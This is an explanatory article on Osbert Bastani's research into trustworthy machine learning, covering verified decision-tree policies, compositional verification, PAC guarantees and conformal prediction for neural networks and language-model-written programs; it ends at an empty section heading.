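# Osbert Bastani on formal guarantees as a route to trustworthy AI

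## What Bastani means by trustworthy machine learning

Osbert Bastani is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who works on making computer systems reliable when some of their parts are machine learning models. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, but a machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and even a very good one is sometimes wrong. Software that contains such models now steers robots and informs decisions in hospitals and courts, so Bastani's central question is how anyone can trust a system when some of its parts will make mistakes. He calls those parts "intrinsically fallible components" in *Research Statement*, an undated document whose latest references are from 2024.

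Bastani came to trustworthy machine learning from programming languages. He took his doctorate at Stanford under Alex Aiken and then spent a year at MIT with Armando Solar-Lezama, who both work on analyzing programs or writing them automatically. According to *In the Spotlight*, a profile by his department, Penn CIS, he started with verifying safety-critical software, which became harder as that software began to include machine learning. He joined Penn in 2018. His research group there, trustML@Penn, still works at the intersection of programming languages and machine learning.

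### What a proof can cover

A wheeled robot that must avoid obstacles can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Its camera takes ten images a second. A neural network marks the obstacles in each image, and a short piece of ordinary code called the planner chooses whether to drive or brake. Together they form a neurosymbolic program, which is ordinary code that calls neural networks as components. A controller's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, which here consists of the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. A person wrote this robot's policy, but many robots learn theirs from data.

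A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, for example that a robot must never touch an obstacle. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the system meets its specification for every input or state covered, under stated assumptions. Testing cannot do this, because a system that has run safely a thousand times could still fail on the next run.

The proof for the planner takes a few lines. Suppose the robot never exceeds 2 metres per second, its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second squared, the obstacles stand still, and the planner brakes as soon as the network reports an obstacle within 1.2 metres. A vehicle braking at rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops, which here is at most 1 metre. The robot travels at most 0.2 metres between consecutive images, so an obstacle more than 1.2 metres away in one image is still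 more than 1 metre away in the next, and the robot has room to stop. The proof requires no trial runs and covers infinitely many cases, since it holds for every speed up to the limit and every starting distance beyond 1.2 metres.

It also assumes that the network reported the obstacle. A proof that the detector never misses one would need its own specification, a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixel values show an obstacle. Engineers train a network on labelled photographs because nobody has such a definition, and anyone who could write one down could run it in place of the network. Even with a definition, the claim would almost certainly be false, and so could not be proved, because detectors do miss things, such as a glass door or a dark coat in a dark corridor. Bastani treats the point as settled, writing that engineers "can never guarantee" that a network detects every obstacle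 in front of a robot.

Narrower claims about the network can be proved. A verification tool can prove that changing the pixel brightness in a given photograph by less than some small limit won't change the network's answer. But if the network missed a chair in the photograph, the proof shows only that it would still miss the chair after any of those changes.

What engineers can get for detection in general is a bound on how often it fails. A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") has this form:

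Pr[error rate ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

The error rate is the share of future cases that the model gets wrong. The outer probability concerns the random selection of the calibration data, which are labelled examples kept out of training and used to establish the guarantee. Suppose ε = 1% and δ = 5%, and the engineer tests the detector on 299 new photographs of obstacles at the distance where braking has to begin. If the detector's true miss rate at that distance were above 1%, its chance of detecting all 299 obstacles would be below 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An engineer who certifies the detector only if it misses none therefore has at most a 5% chance of certifying one that is worse than claimed. Combined with the planner's proof, this guarantee extends to the whole robot, which stops in at least 99% of its encounters with obstacles. Few real detectors would detect all 299 obstacles, so Bastani's methods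 have the model return a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the true one at the chosen rate.

The 99% figure holds only if the photographs come from the same source as the scenes the robot will meet. Moving the robot to another building can create a mismatch, which statisticians call distribution shift. The percentage also applies only to what the engineer sampled, which in this case was encounters. A 1% error rate over all the camera's images would allow a miss every ten seconds on average.

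### Two strategies

In *Towards Verifiable Machine Learning*, an October 2022 talk to a Penn seminar on safe autonomy, Bastani described two strategies for verifying systems of this kind. The first takes "any given model", whatever its inner workings, and quantifies its uncertainty with a PAC guarantee. The rest of the system then uses that uncertainty to stay safe. The robot's planner, for example, slows down when the network's output leaves open whether something is in the way.

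The second strategy replaces the model with a program simple enough to check. Bastani's example was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. If the obstacle is within 1.2 metres and the robot is moving, for instance, the action is to brake. The tree is checked with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. The engineer gives the solver the tree, the equations of the robot's motion and the opposite of the specification, namely that the robot touches an obstacle. If the solver establishes that no values satisfy all of these, no collision can happen under those equations. If it finds such values, they describe a crash and show the designer what to fix.

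The two strategies compete less than they seem to, because they suit different parts of the same machine. A tree works well when a few numbers describe the state, so the solver can check the controller. A tree would be poor at finding a chair among a million pixels, so the detector needs the statistical strategy. The solver's result has no error rate, but it applies to a set of equations, which a wet floor can make wrong. A PAC guarantee applies to real images but allows a known share of failures, and it no longer holds when the kind of images changes. Bastani ended the talk with work then under way on preserving guarantees under distribution shift.

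### From verified policies to code written by language models

The first major result in this work came in 2018 from the research on checkable programs, when Bastani, Yewen Pu and Solar-Lezama used a method called VIPER to train a decision tree to play a toy version of the video game Pong, and proved the tree correct. Bastani describes this as, to the best of his knowledge, the first formally verified closed-loop guarantee for a learned policy. "Closed-loop" means that the proof covers how the policy and its surroundings affect each other over time, whereas a proof about the network and the photograph covers one answer to one input.

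Statistical guarantees came soon after, with a 2020 paper on deep neural networks by Sangdon Park, Bastani and two colleagues. In *Statistical Guarantees for Trustworthy Deep Learning*, an undated talk from his time as a research assistant professor (a post he had left by October 2022), Bastani listed the failings of neural networks as overconfidence, lack of robustness and being hard to interpret. Both remedies he offered were statistical, and neither decision trees nor solvers appear in the abstract. His emphasis had shifted to statistical guarantees, but he still worked on verified policies. In 2021 he and several colleagues proved that a set of driving policies stays safe on any road assembled from a fixed stock of straights and turns.

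The layout of the research statement reflects the move. Probabilistic guarantees take up most of the part on trustworthy systems. The verified Pong policy appears in a different part, on generating neurosymbolic programs automatically, where ease of verification is one merit of programs alongside readability and better behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The notion of a specification is also looser for neurosymbolic programs. A traditional program either meets its specification or fails it, but Bastani writes that a neurosymbolic program's specification is typically an objective to maximise, such as accuracy, because the learned components will inevitably make some mistakes.

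The statement extends the 2022 talk with composition, which combines guarantees for individual learned components into a guarantee for the whole system. The simplest method is to add the bounds on the components' failure rates. Suppose the robot's detector fails in at most 1% of encounters, and a second network, which estimates the robot's position, also fails in at most 1%. Then one or both fail in at most 2% of encounters, regardless of how their failures are related, and ordinary proof can cover the remaining code. The combined bound is safe but pessimistic. Fifty learned components at 1% each would give a bound of 50%, which is too high to be useful, so this method needs few components or very small error rates.

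By 2026 Bastani was speaking about a different unreliable component, the large language model. Bastani (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential of Coding LLMs*, a talk at the University of Chicago that February, discussed "code actions", in which a model writes code to use a software library or to do something in the outside world. One series of projects applies them to the simulated environments in which robots train. For example, a language model writes the reward function, the code that scores a robot's attempts while it learns. The research statement had already reported that reward functions written this way beat human-written ones on a benchmark of dexterous manipulation tasks, and that the approach had helped train a real four-legged robot to walk. Such a function comes with no proof, and the evidence for it is that the robot performs well. The talk also covered Quasar, a programming language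 meant to make code actions faster, more secure and more reliable.

The Chicago abstract mentions neither verification nor PAC guarantees, but one abstract is thin evidence that Bastani has changed his mind. He had already co-written a paper on PAC guarantees for code-writing models in 2023, and the biography printed with the abstract still gives his main interest as building reliable systems out of "(unreliable)" models. More likely, he is asking the same question about newer technology. The question is harder there, because a program that acts on the outside world can go wrong in ways that nobody thought to write into a specification, unlike a missed obstacle, which is one well-understood kind of error.

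### What the course includes

In the same spring, Bastani taught Penn's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026) with Rajeev Alur, a Penn colleague and frequent co-author. The syllabus is the best guide to how broadly he uses the term. The course description covers safety, fairness, and explaining decisions to the people with a stake in them. His research also addresses these concerns. Penn CIS mentions a project to allocate scarce medicines among health facilities in Sierra Leone, where an accurate model could still distribute the supply unfairly.

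Bastani and Alur tentatively list four topics. The first is robustness to inputs that an attacker has altered or that differ from the training data. The second, uncertainty quantification, includes the statistical guarantees. The third, interpretability and explainability, concerns the reasons behind a model's output. The fourth is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Penn's lecture schedule has one session with formal methods in its title and six on distribution shift or uncertainty, a balance similar to that in the research statement. The description also mentions ensuring that decisions are "always safe". A PAC guarantee cannot ensure that, and Bastani does not think it is possible for anything that depends on a camera and a neural network.

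The schedule does not mark which lectures belong to alignment. The obvious candidates are the one on reinforcement learning from human feedback and the one after it, listed as "Direct Policy Optimization" and presumably about direct preference optimisation, a simpler related method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a second model is trained to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Nobody writes a specification of what people want, which enters only through their comparisons, so a verifier would have nothing precise to check the finished model against.

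In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious role for formal methods in AI safety. They want to show that an AI system is safe by using a mathematical model of its surroundings, a safety specification and a verifier. Bastani is not among the paper's seventeen authors, and web and news searches found no statement by him on guaranteed safe AI or on catastrophic risk from AI. Two of the seventeen are on Penn's reading list for the course, both for older technical work: Christian Szegedy for a 2014 paper on unexpected weaknesses of neural networks, and Clark Barrett for Reluplex, a 2017 SMT solver built to verify neural networks.

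## Learned programs that can be formally checked

Decision trees are easier to verify than neural networks but harder to train. VIPER, the method behind the verified Pong policy, therefore trains a network first and then copies its behaviour into a tree. The engineer verifies and deploys only the tree, so nobody has to understand the network. If the copy is imperfect, the tree may play worse than the network did, but a proof about the tree still holds because the solver checked the tree itself.

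The plan works only if a tree can perform about as well as a network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) had some reason to expect this, because earlier research suggested that networks beat simpler models by being easier to train, not by representing more complicated behaviour. The paper's results on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, fit that explanation. An older method, which trains a tree directly instead of copying a network, scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. A tree copied from a network scored the full 200, even though it contained only one yes-or-no question.

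### How VIPER copies a network

The simplest way to copy a network is to record it playing and fit a tree to the recording. This tends to fail because the tree makes small mistakes, which lead it into situations that the network never got into and the recording doesn't cover. DAGGER, an algorithm from 2011, solves the problem by letting the copy play and asking the network what it would have done. VIPER builds on DAGGER and repeats four steps:

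1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. (The first round uses the network.)
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Weight each state by how much the worst action there would cost.
4. Fit a new tree to the weighted data.

After a fixed number of rounds, which was 80 for the Atari version of Pong, VIPER returns the best tree it has produced. The third step is the new one. The weight of a state *s* is

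*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the network's expected total reward from *s* onwards. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its expected total reward if it takes action *a* first and then continues as usual. The minimum is over all available actions.

Suppose the data hold 100 states from a game of Pong. In 90 of them the ball is far away, and the worst move loses 0.1 points. In the other 10 the ball is about to arrive, and the worst move loses 10 points. Tree A agrees with the network in 85 of the far states but only 5 of the near ones. Tree B is the same size and agrees in 60 far states and all 10 near ones. Tree A makes 10 mistakes and tree B makes 30, so an algorithm that counts mistakes picks A. VIPER weights each mistake by the points the worst move would lose, which gives totals of 50.5 for A and 3 for B, so it picks B, the better player. An algorithm that counts mistakes would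 have to keep growing the tree to get a good player, and many of the extra nodes would imitate the network in states where the move hardly matters. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues also prove a theorem about performance, but it covers an idealised algorithm called Q-DAGGER. Let *J* be a policy's expected cost over a task of *T* steps, and let *ε* be the average weighted error in training. After enough rounds, with high probability, one of the copies satisfies

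*J*(copy) ≤ *J*(network) + *Tε* + a term that barely grows with *T*

DAGGER's older bound multiplies *Tε* by the most reward that one wrong action can lose. That amount can grow with *T*, since a single bad push in cart-pole can drop the pole and forfeit all later reward. In the new bound, *ε* accounts for the reward lost through mistakes, so the bound is better only when the copy is accurate in the states where a wrong action loses the most reward.

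The theorem also requires a convex training loss, which roughly means that the learner can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Decision trees don't have one, so VIPER is a heuristic version of Q-DAGGER and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem therefore can't guarantee how well the tree will play, but this doesn't affect safety, since the solver checks the finished tree however the engineer obtained it.

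### Turning Pong into constraints

The toy version of Pong has no opponent. A ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The specification is that the player never loses.

A solver can't check an endless game step by step, so the paper's proof covers a short stretch of play that repeats. The claim is that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to go down the screen and come back. If the claim holds for every starting state in the upper half, it applies again after each return, and the player never misses.

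Each question in the tree compares one number with a threshold. The questions therefore cut the space of states into regions, and the paddle makes the same move throughout each region. The ball travels in straight lines between bounces. Once the regions also account for the bounces, the next state within each region is a linear function of the current one. The engineer creates five variables for every step and writes down the rules that link each step to the next. Z3, a widely used SMT solver, then looks for values that meet three conditions at once:

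- the ball starts in the upper half;
- every step follows the rules of the game and the choices of the tree;
- the ball is not in the upper half at any of the next 40 steps.

If no such values exist, the tree never loses. A tree with 31 nodes has only 16 leaves, which keeps the search small. Many neural networks are also linear within regions, but each unit added to a network can double the number of regions.

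The first tree failed the check. It had 31 nodes and a perfect average score over 50 test games, yet Z3 found a case where the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. The original network handled that case correctly, so the copying had introduced the flaw. (The network might have lost in some other case, which the team had no way of checking.)

Bastani and colleagues studied the failure and found two repairs. One adds a question at the top of the tree, which chooses a safer action in the region where the tree went wrong. The other makes the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the player never loses. The paper's headline claim is therefore true only of a repaired system, and the longer paddle repairs the game without changing the policy. Still, the failure is the best evidence for the method. The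 flaw had not appeared in fifty perfect games, but the solver found it and produced an example that people could use to fix it.

A person had to make those repairs. In *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, Wang and Zhu move the verifier into the training loop, so that training reduces the violations the verifier cannot rule out.

### Weaker proofs for harder tasks

The proof for toy Pong requires the game's equations. The team didn't have them for the Atari version, so it checked only robustness, meaning how far the numbers describing a state can change before the policy picks a different action. For a tree, the solver finds the nearest state that leads to a leaf with a different action. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, the 2017 solver for neural networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states for a less precise version of this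 check on a network, and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

Robustness is a much weaker property than never losing. A policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust but plays terribly. The speed comparison is also dated. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes network verifiers as increasingly scalable, although memory use is still a problem for large networks. In a case study, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2024) guarantees that a spacecraft controlled by a neural network reaches its goal and avoids unsafe behaviour. It does this without a tree, so copying a network into a simpler program is no longer the only way to get a closed-loop proof.

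For cart-pole, Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up, but the proof covers only the first ten time steps. It also replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. The team then tried to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its goal and stays there. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, despite their perfect scores. The team got a stable tree by copying a classical controller from control theory instead of a neural network. They then used a more accurate approximation to prove that this tree is stable in a small region around the upright position.

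The largest example was half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. The tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, which is 96% of the network's 4,189. Trees can therefore imitate networks on fairly complicated control tasks. But the paper reports no safety proof for this tree, and verification scales to harder tasks much less well than imitation does.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that VIPER's trees are often not the best possible for their size. They compared VIPER with a method that searches directly for the best small tree, on 13 tasks with at most eight leaves per tree. Given two hours, the direct search matched or beat VIPER on 11 of them. In one task, an agent crosses a frozen lake full of holes. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER scored 0.19 and the direct search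 scored 0.68. VIPER was copying the best possible policy here instead of a neural network, and it used some of the tree's few questions to imitate that policy in a part of the lake that the small tree never reached.

This doesn't affect the validity of any proof, but it means smaller trees, which are easier to check, may exist. But the direct search requires a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, whereas VIPER can learn from a simulator. VIPER also did better on tic-tac-toe, the task with the most states.

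### Where the state and the equations come from

VIPER needs someone to choose the numbers that describe the state, and a proof of correctness needs equations for how those numbers change. In footnotes, Bastani and colleagues say they consider hand-chosen state variables reasonable for safety-critical systems, and note that most verification needs a model written in such variables anyway. They also argue that the equations are available for most real robots, even sophisticated ones such as the walking robot Atlas.

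This is convincing for the robot's own body but less so for its surroundings. The equations for Atlas don't predict what a pedestrian will do, and the paper's introduction mentions human behaviour as something self-driving cars must handle. The state variables have the same problem as the obstacle detector, since on a real robot they often come from a neural network whose mistakes the proof doesn't cover.

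Researchers outside Bastani's group have run into the same difficulty. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a complete proof for a car controller that contains a neural network, but calls the example a toy because real environments are far more complicated. It suggests designing systems so that the safety-critical properties, such as staying on the road, can be verified, and letting the neural components optimise everything else.

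### Verifying a road one segment at a time

Trees also typically work badly with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, including Bastani and Alur, therefore kept the neural networks and simplified the task. Their system drives a simulated miniature racing car, and the specification is that the car must not hit the walls.

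Verifying a whole lap at once is impractical. The verifier tracks the set of all states the car could be in, and at each step it has to round that set outwards to keep the calculation manageable. Over a long drive the rounding errors build up until the set touches the walls, even if the real car never would. The team instead divided tracks into five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. Each kind has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, directions and speeds. The proof then has two parts:

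- from any state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without hitting a wall;
- every state in an exit region lies in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

Together these imply that the car is safe on any track made from the five segments, of any length and in any order. The car isn't given its current segment, so another network predicts it from the LiDAR readings. The prediction is sometimes wrong, for example when a corner is still out of range. The proof covers the complete controller, including these errors.

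The entry regions are small. The computed one is 8 centimetres wide, on a track 1.5 metres wide, and the car has to point within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. The proof used slightly larger regions. The team split each turn into 1,000 cases, which took between 6 and 12 hours each on average, or about 36,500 hours of computing for the four turns, run in parallel on an 80-core machine. They also cut the LiDAR from 1,081 beams to 21, because the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with the number of beams. They held the throttle constant and included no other cars on the track.

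Bastani sees this work as a way to bring formal methods to environments that vary. It does remove one serious limitation, since the engineer no longer has to know the road's layout in advance. But the engineer still has to know which kinds of segments the road can contain, and a new kind, such as a junction or a 100-degree turn, would need its own proof.

Later work has kept the idea of segments. *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (2023) trains the controllers for the worst possible sequence of segments, so that each controller leaves the car well placed for any segment that follows. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) includes a racing car that moves on a grid. Its controller is guaranteed to handle any sequence of segments, but the guarantee again assumes that the perception network makes no mistakes.

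### Readable programs and proved programs

*Interpretable, Robust, and Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, 2020) listed readability and ease of verification as separate advantages of structured policies, and a policy can have one without the other. The Atari Pong tree, with 769 nodes, is easy for a solver to analyse but far too big for most people to take in. The first toy Pong tree was wrong, even though it was short enough to read. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which extended VIPER to teams of agents, limited its trees to six levels of questions so that people could follow them.

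Bastani's work on readability relies on program synthesis, in which an algorithm searches for a program that does what the user wants. Most research on interpretable models starts from a fixed type of model, such as decision trees. In *Interpretable Machine Learning via Program Synthesis*, a January talk at UCLA, Bastani (2023) argued that users can instead design a type of model to suit their problem by defining a small programming language, whose building blocks might include if-then-else statements and loops. Every program in the language is a possible model, and the algorithm looks for one that performs well. For instance, a biologist could choose building blocks that correspond to biological mechanisms and get a model whose predictions are described in those terms.

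Bastani's example from biology was ongoing work on RNA splicing. When a cell reads a gene, it first makes an RNA copy, then cuts out some stretches and joins up the rest. Predicting where the cuts fall is hard, and the most accurate models are neural networks that give little insight into why a cut happens where it does. *Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which Bastani and Solar-Lezama co-authored, is probably a result of that project. The model is still a neural network, but one part predicts where certain proteins attach to the RNA, and a separate part uses those positions to predict the cuts. A biologist can delete a protein's attachment site from the model and see which cuts change.

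This comes with some loss of accuracy compared with SpliceAI, a leading opaque network. The model has no proof, and it is hard to see what a proof would establish, since nobody has a specification of where human cells cut their RNA. The team instead compared the model's predicted attachment sites with laboratory measurements it hadn't trained on. The predictions matched those measurements better than the sites from the standard protein descriptions it started with.

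## Statistical guarantees for networks that cannot be checked

Bastani's statistical strategy treats the network as a black box that scores each possible answer. It uses the scores to choose a set of possible answers, called a prediction set, and bounds how often that set leaves out the correct answer. The mathematics is the same for a small image classifier and the largest language model.

Most networks already produce a probability for each answer, but these probabilities are often overconfident. Bastani also prefers sets because an ordinary path planner can steer around a set of possible obstacles without modification, whereas engineers would have to redesign it to use probabilities.

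### Choosing the threshold

The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 12* (2024), from Bastani's course on trustworthy machine learning, introduces the method with a photograph of a plunger. The network gives "toilet seat" a score of 0.5, "plunger" 0.4 and "cat" 0.1, so its best guess is wrong. The prediction set for an image *x* contains every label *y* that scores at least a threshold τ:

*C*(*x*) = {*y* : *f*(*y* | *x*) ≥ τ}

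At τ = 0.45 the set contains only "toilet seat" and misses the true label. At 0.35 it also contains "plunger", and at 0.05 it contains all three labels. Lower thresholds give larger sets that miss less often, so the engineer wants the highest threshold that keeps misses acceptably rare. The method tries thresholds on *n* calibration examples and picks the largest τ for which at most *k* true labels fall outside their sets, where *k* depends on *n*, ε and δ.

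The proof is shortest for *k* = 0, where τ is simply the lowest score that any true label received in the calibration data. Let τ* be the threshold at which the sets would miss exactly a share ε of future cases. The method fails only if it picks a threshold above τ*, and for that to happen all *n* true labels must have scored above τ*. Each does so with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others, so

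Pr[failure] ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

The right-hand side is at most δ when *n* ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this bound gives 93 examples, and solving (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ directly gives 90.

The same calculation produced the figure of 299 photographs for the robot's detector, which had to miss none of them. Here the engineer can always lower τ until nothing is missing, because a low enough threshold keeps every label. This matters because, as Bastani (2021) explains in *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching*, learning theory can't show that a network is good at detecting pedestrians. At best it shows that the network is nearly as good as the best one of its type, which may itself be bad. But it can bound a kind of error that some setting is certain to avoid. Missing pedestrians is such an error, because a detector that reports a pedestrian in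 every image never misses one. The guarantee therefore holds even for a terrible network, although its label sets will be enormous.

With *k* = 0, one unusual calibration example can lower the threshold for every future case. If the engineer allows one miss, the same ε and δ require 130 examples, and the threshold rises to the second-lowest score. Extra calibration data can therefore make the prediction sets smaller without weakening the guarantee.

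This takes far less work than the proof for the miniature racing car, because 90 labelled examples and a sorted list of scores are enough to bound the error rate of a network of any size.

### One probability or two

Ordinary conformal prediction gives a marginal guarantee, which has a single error rate α:

Pr[the set contains the true label] ≥ 1 − α

The probability is over the draw of both the calibration data and the new case. Suppose the engineer has 19 calibration examples and again uses the lowest true-label score as the threshold. A twentieth example from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lowest, which makes α 5%.

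Nineteen examples are far fewer than 90, but the 5% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. A hospital draws only one set and may use it for years. With 19 examples, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the threshold misses more than 5% of future cases, and a 14% chance that it misses more than 10%. The PAC guarantee limits the chance of such an unlucky draw to δ, so it better suits a system that someone calibrates once and then relies on.

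### Carrying sets through a program

A guarantee for one network doesn't by itself cover the software around it. Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*, extend the guarantee to that software with abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of possible values to bound all its possible results.

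Their example is a program that counts the people near the left edge of a photograph. There are two, but the detector misses one, so the ordinary program returns 1. The conformal version of the detector labels each detection as certain or merely possible. It finds one certain person and two possible ones near the left edge, so the program returns the range 1 to 3. The labels describe a set of possible lists of people, and the range covers the count for every list in that set. If the set contains the true list, the range must contain the true count, so the counting code adds no errors of its own.

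The team also calibrates the final count directly by checking how far the program's answers usually are from the truth. In the example, this gives 1 ± 1, or 0 to 2. The true count lies in both ranges unless one misses it, so the program can return their overlap, 1 to 2. The error rates of the two ranges add up, as they did for the robot's two networks.

Ramalingam and colleagues tested this on ten programs that read lists of handwritten digits, most of them blurred with artificial noise, and on twelve that analyse photographs. They used the PAC version throughout and aimed for 90% coverage. The table gives the average number of values in the final set for four of the programs.

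| Program | Final answer calibrated directly | Sets carried through the program | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of a list of digits | 16.5 | 31.4 | 16.6 |
| Number of people and cars | 64.9 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Number of people within 100 pixels of a car | 132.4 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Largest distance between two people, in pixels | 1,139 | 2,587 | 809 |

Neither method is always better, and the combination is never much worse than the better of the two. Every program met its target. On the photographs, the combined sets contained the correct answer at least 99% of the time, so they were larger than a 90% target requires. A set of seven possible values for the number of people and cars could be useful, but a set of 809 possible distances probably isn't.

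The method looks better for searching a collection of images. When checking whether at least three people or cars were near the top of the picture, the combined method left 18% of the photographs undecided, compared with 45% when checking near the left edge. Someone would have to look through the undecided photographs, but would miss very few of the relevant ones.

A talk abstract hosted by the University of British Columbia, *Specifying Machine Learning Components with Conformal Prediction*, describes this approach as constructing specifications for learned components. The statement "the true list is in this set" is precise enough for the rest of the program to rely on, even without a definition of "person" in terms of pixels.

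### The error budget

When components are combined, each one uses up part of the permitted error. For a program that makes *N* predictions, Bastani allows each prediction ε/*N* and δ/*N*. Suppose a system has 100 separately calibrated components and must meet ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 overall. Each component then gets ε = 0.0005 and δ = 0.0001. By the simple bound, it needs log(10,000)/0.0005 examples, or about 18,400, compared with 93 at the original ε and δ. Nearly all of the increase comes from ε, since dividing δ by 100 only doubles the requirement. If the components need different labels, the whole system needs about 1.84 million labeled examples.

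Calibrating the whole system avoids this. The engineer runs it on 93 tasks with known answers and adjusts a single threshold until the final sets contain all the known answers. The number of components no longer matters, because the engineer checks only the final answers. But the engineer must have the whole program in advance and must recalibrate when any part of it changes. A company that sells a detector for use in other people's programs can't do that, so it still needs a guarantee for the detector alone.

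### Programs that a language model writes

Quasar, the programming language that Bastani's group designed for code actions, also uses end-to-end calibration. It separates a program's internal logic from its external calls, such as a question to another model or a request to send an email (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, *QUASAR*, 2025, revised 2026). Language models struggle to write Quasar directly, so they write a restricted form of Python, which a compiler translates into Quasar.

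The restriction reduces performance only slightly. With GPT-5 writing the programs, Quasar answered 71.4% of questions correctly on GQA, a set of questions about everyday pictures, compared with 71.8% for ordinary Python. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, it scored 63.4%, compared with 64.5% for Python. The separation also lets Quasar group its requests for a user's permission, which reduced interruptions by 26% on both benchmarks.

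For conformal prediction, external calls to models return sets of possible values. If an if-statement's condition could be true or false, Quasar runs both branches and keeps both results. The final answer can be certain even when some intermediate results are not. One example program checks whether a picture contains an alcoholic drink. Two of the detected drinks are certain and two are uncertain, but the answer is "yes" in every case, so the final set contains only "yes".

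Running both branches is harmless when the calls only look something up, but it would be a problem if one branch sent an email. Engineers have to supply a set-valued version of each external function, and it is less obvious what that version should do when the function has side effects.

Mell and colleagues first tune a threshold for each model, then scale all the thresholds with one number calibrated on final answers. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate over 100 random splits of the data was 7.9% on GQA and 8.6% on AgentDojo. But the standard deviation on AgentDojo was 12.8 percentage points, so some splits went well over the target. AgentDojo has only 93 tasks, and the team chose the threshold that just met the target on the validation data, without the safety margin of a PAC guarantee.

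The sets also contained more than one answer for 58% of the tasks on GQA and 84% on AgentDojo, so they often did not settle the question. The team left conformal prediction out of its most realistic test, in which a model answers questions from about 100 documents, because the intermediate results there are free text.

The guarantee from Ramalingam and colleagues does not cover mistakes in the program itself. Their method defines the "true" output as whatever the program would return if its detector made no mistakes. If the programmer confused left with right, the set reliably contains the answer to the wrong question. Quasar's test is stricter because it compares the sets with the right answer to the task and includes programs with faulty logic. This probably explains some of the large sets, which have to make up for bad programs as well as bad predictions. But the test leaves out programs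 that fail to run, about 2% on GQA and 17% on AgentDojo.

Another project uses conformal prediction to identify the program a user wants. Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025), including Bastani, built SmartLabel, a tool that asks the user about examples until all the remaining candidate programs behave identically. It found the intended program on 98% of its benchmarks, compared with at most 65% for earlier methods, and needed fewer than five rounds of questions on average.

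### When the sets are too large

The guarantee alone doesn't rule out a robot that brakes for every possible obstacle and may never arrive, or a set of every possible diagnosis, which doesn't help a doctor. The guarantee's value therefore depends on the quality of the network, and the sets shrink as networks improve, without any new theory. On the digit programs, the average set had 4.4 members when Ramalingam and colleagues added no noise to the images, and 11.6 at the highest noise level.

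Some prediction sets are large only because the answers are complicated. A language model can write the same program in thousands of slightly different ways, which are impractical to read as a list. In *Conformal Structured Prediction*, Zhang, Li and Bastani (2024) restrict prediction sets to those with a simple description. When the answer is a year, for example, the set can be a few intervals. For code, it can be a partial program, which stands for every way of filling its gaps. This makes a set easier to understand but not more certain, and a program that is mostly gaps isn't very useful.

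### What an average can hide

Prediction sets can have 95% coverage overall and still fail on nearly every case in some group. This can happen just because of the denominator used for the error rate. Suppose 2% of a camera's images contain a person. A detector that never reports anyone misses every person, but it is wrong on only 2% of all images, so it easily meets a 5% limit on missed people as a share of all images.

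Bastani therefore lets the programmer choose a conditional guarantee, which applies only to images with people. This is the right choice for a robot, but it makes calibration harder because all 90 examples must now show people. If 2% of images show people, the engineer would have to label about 4,500 random images to find 90 that do.

The same approach works for any group that the engineer can name in advance, such as patients over 70, but it can't cover every individual case. Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that exact coverage for each kind of input is impossible without assumptions about the data, as Hu and Su (2026) note in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*.

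### When the data change

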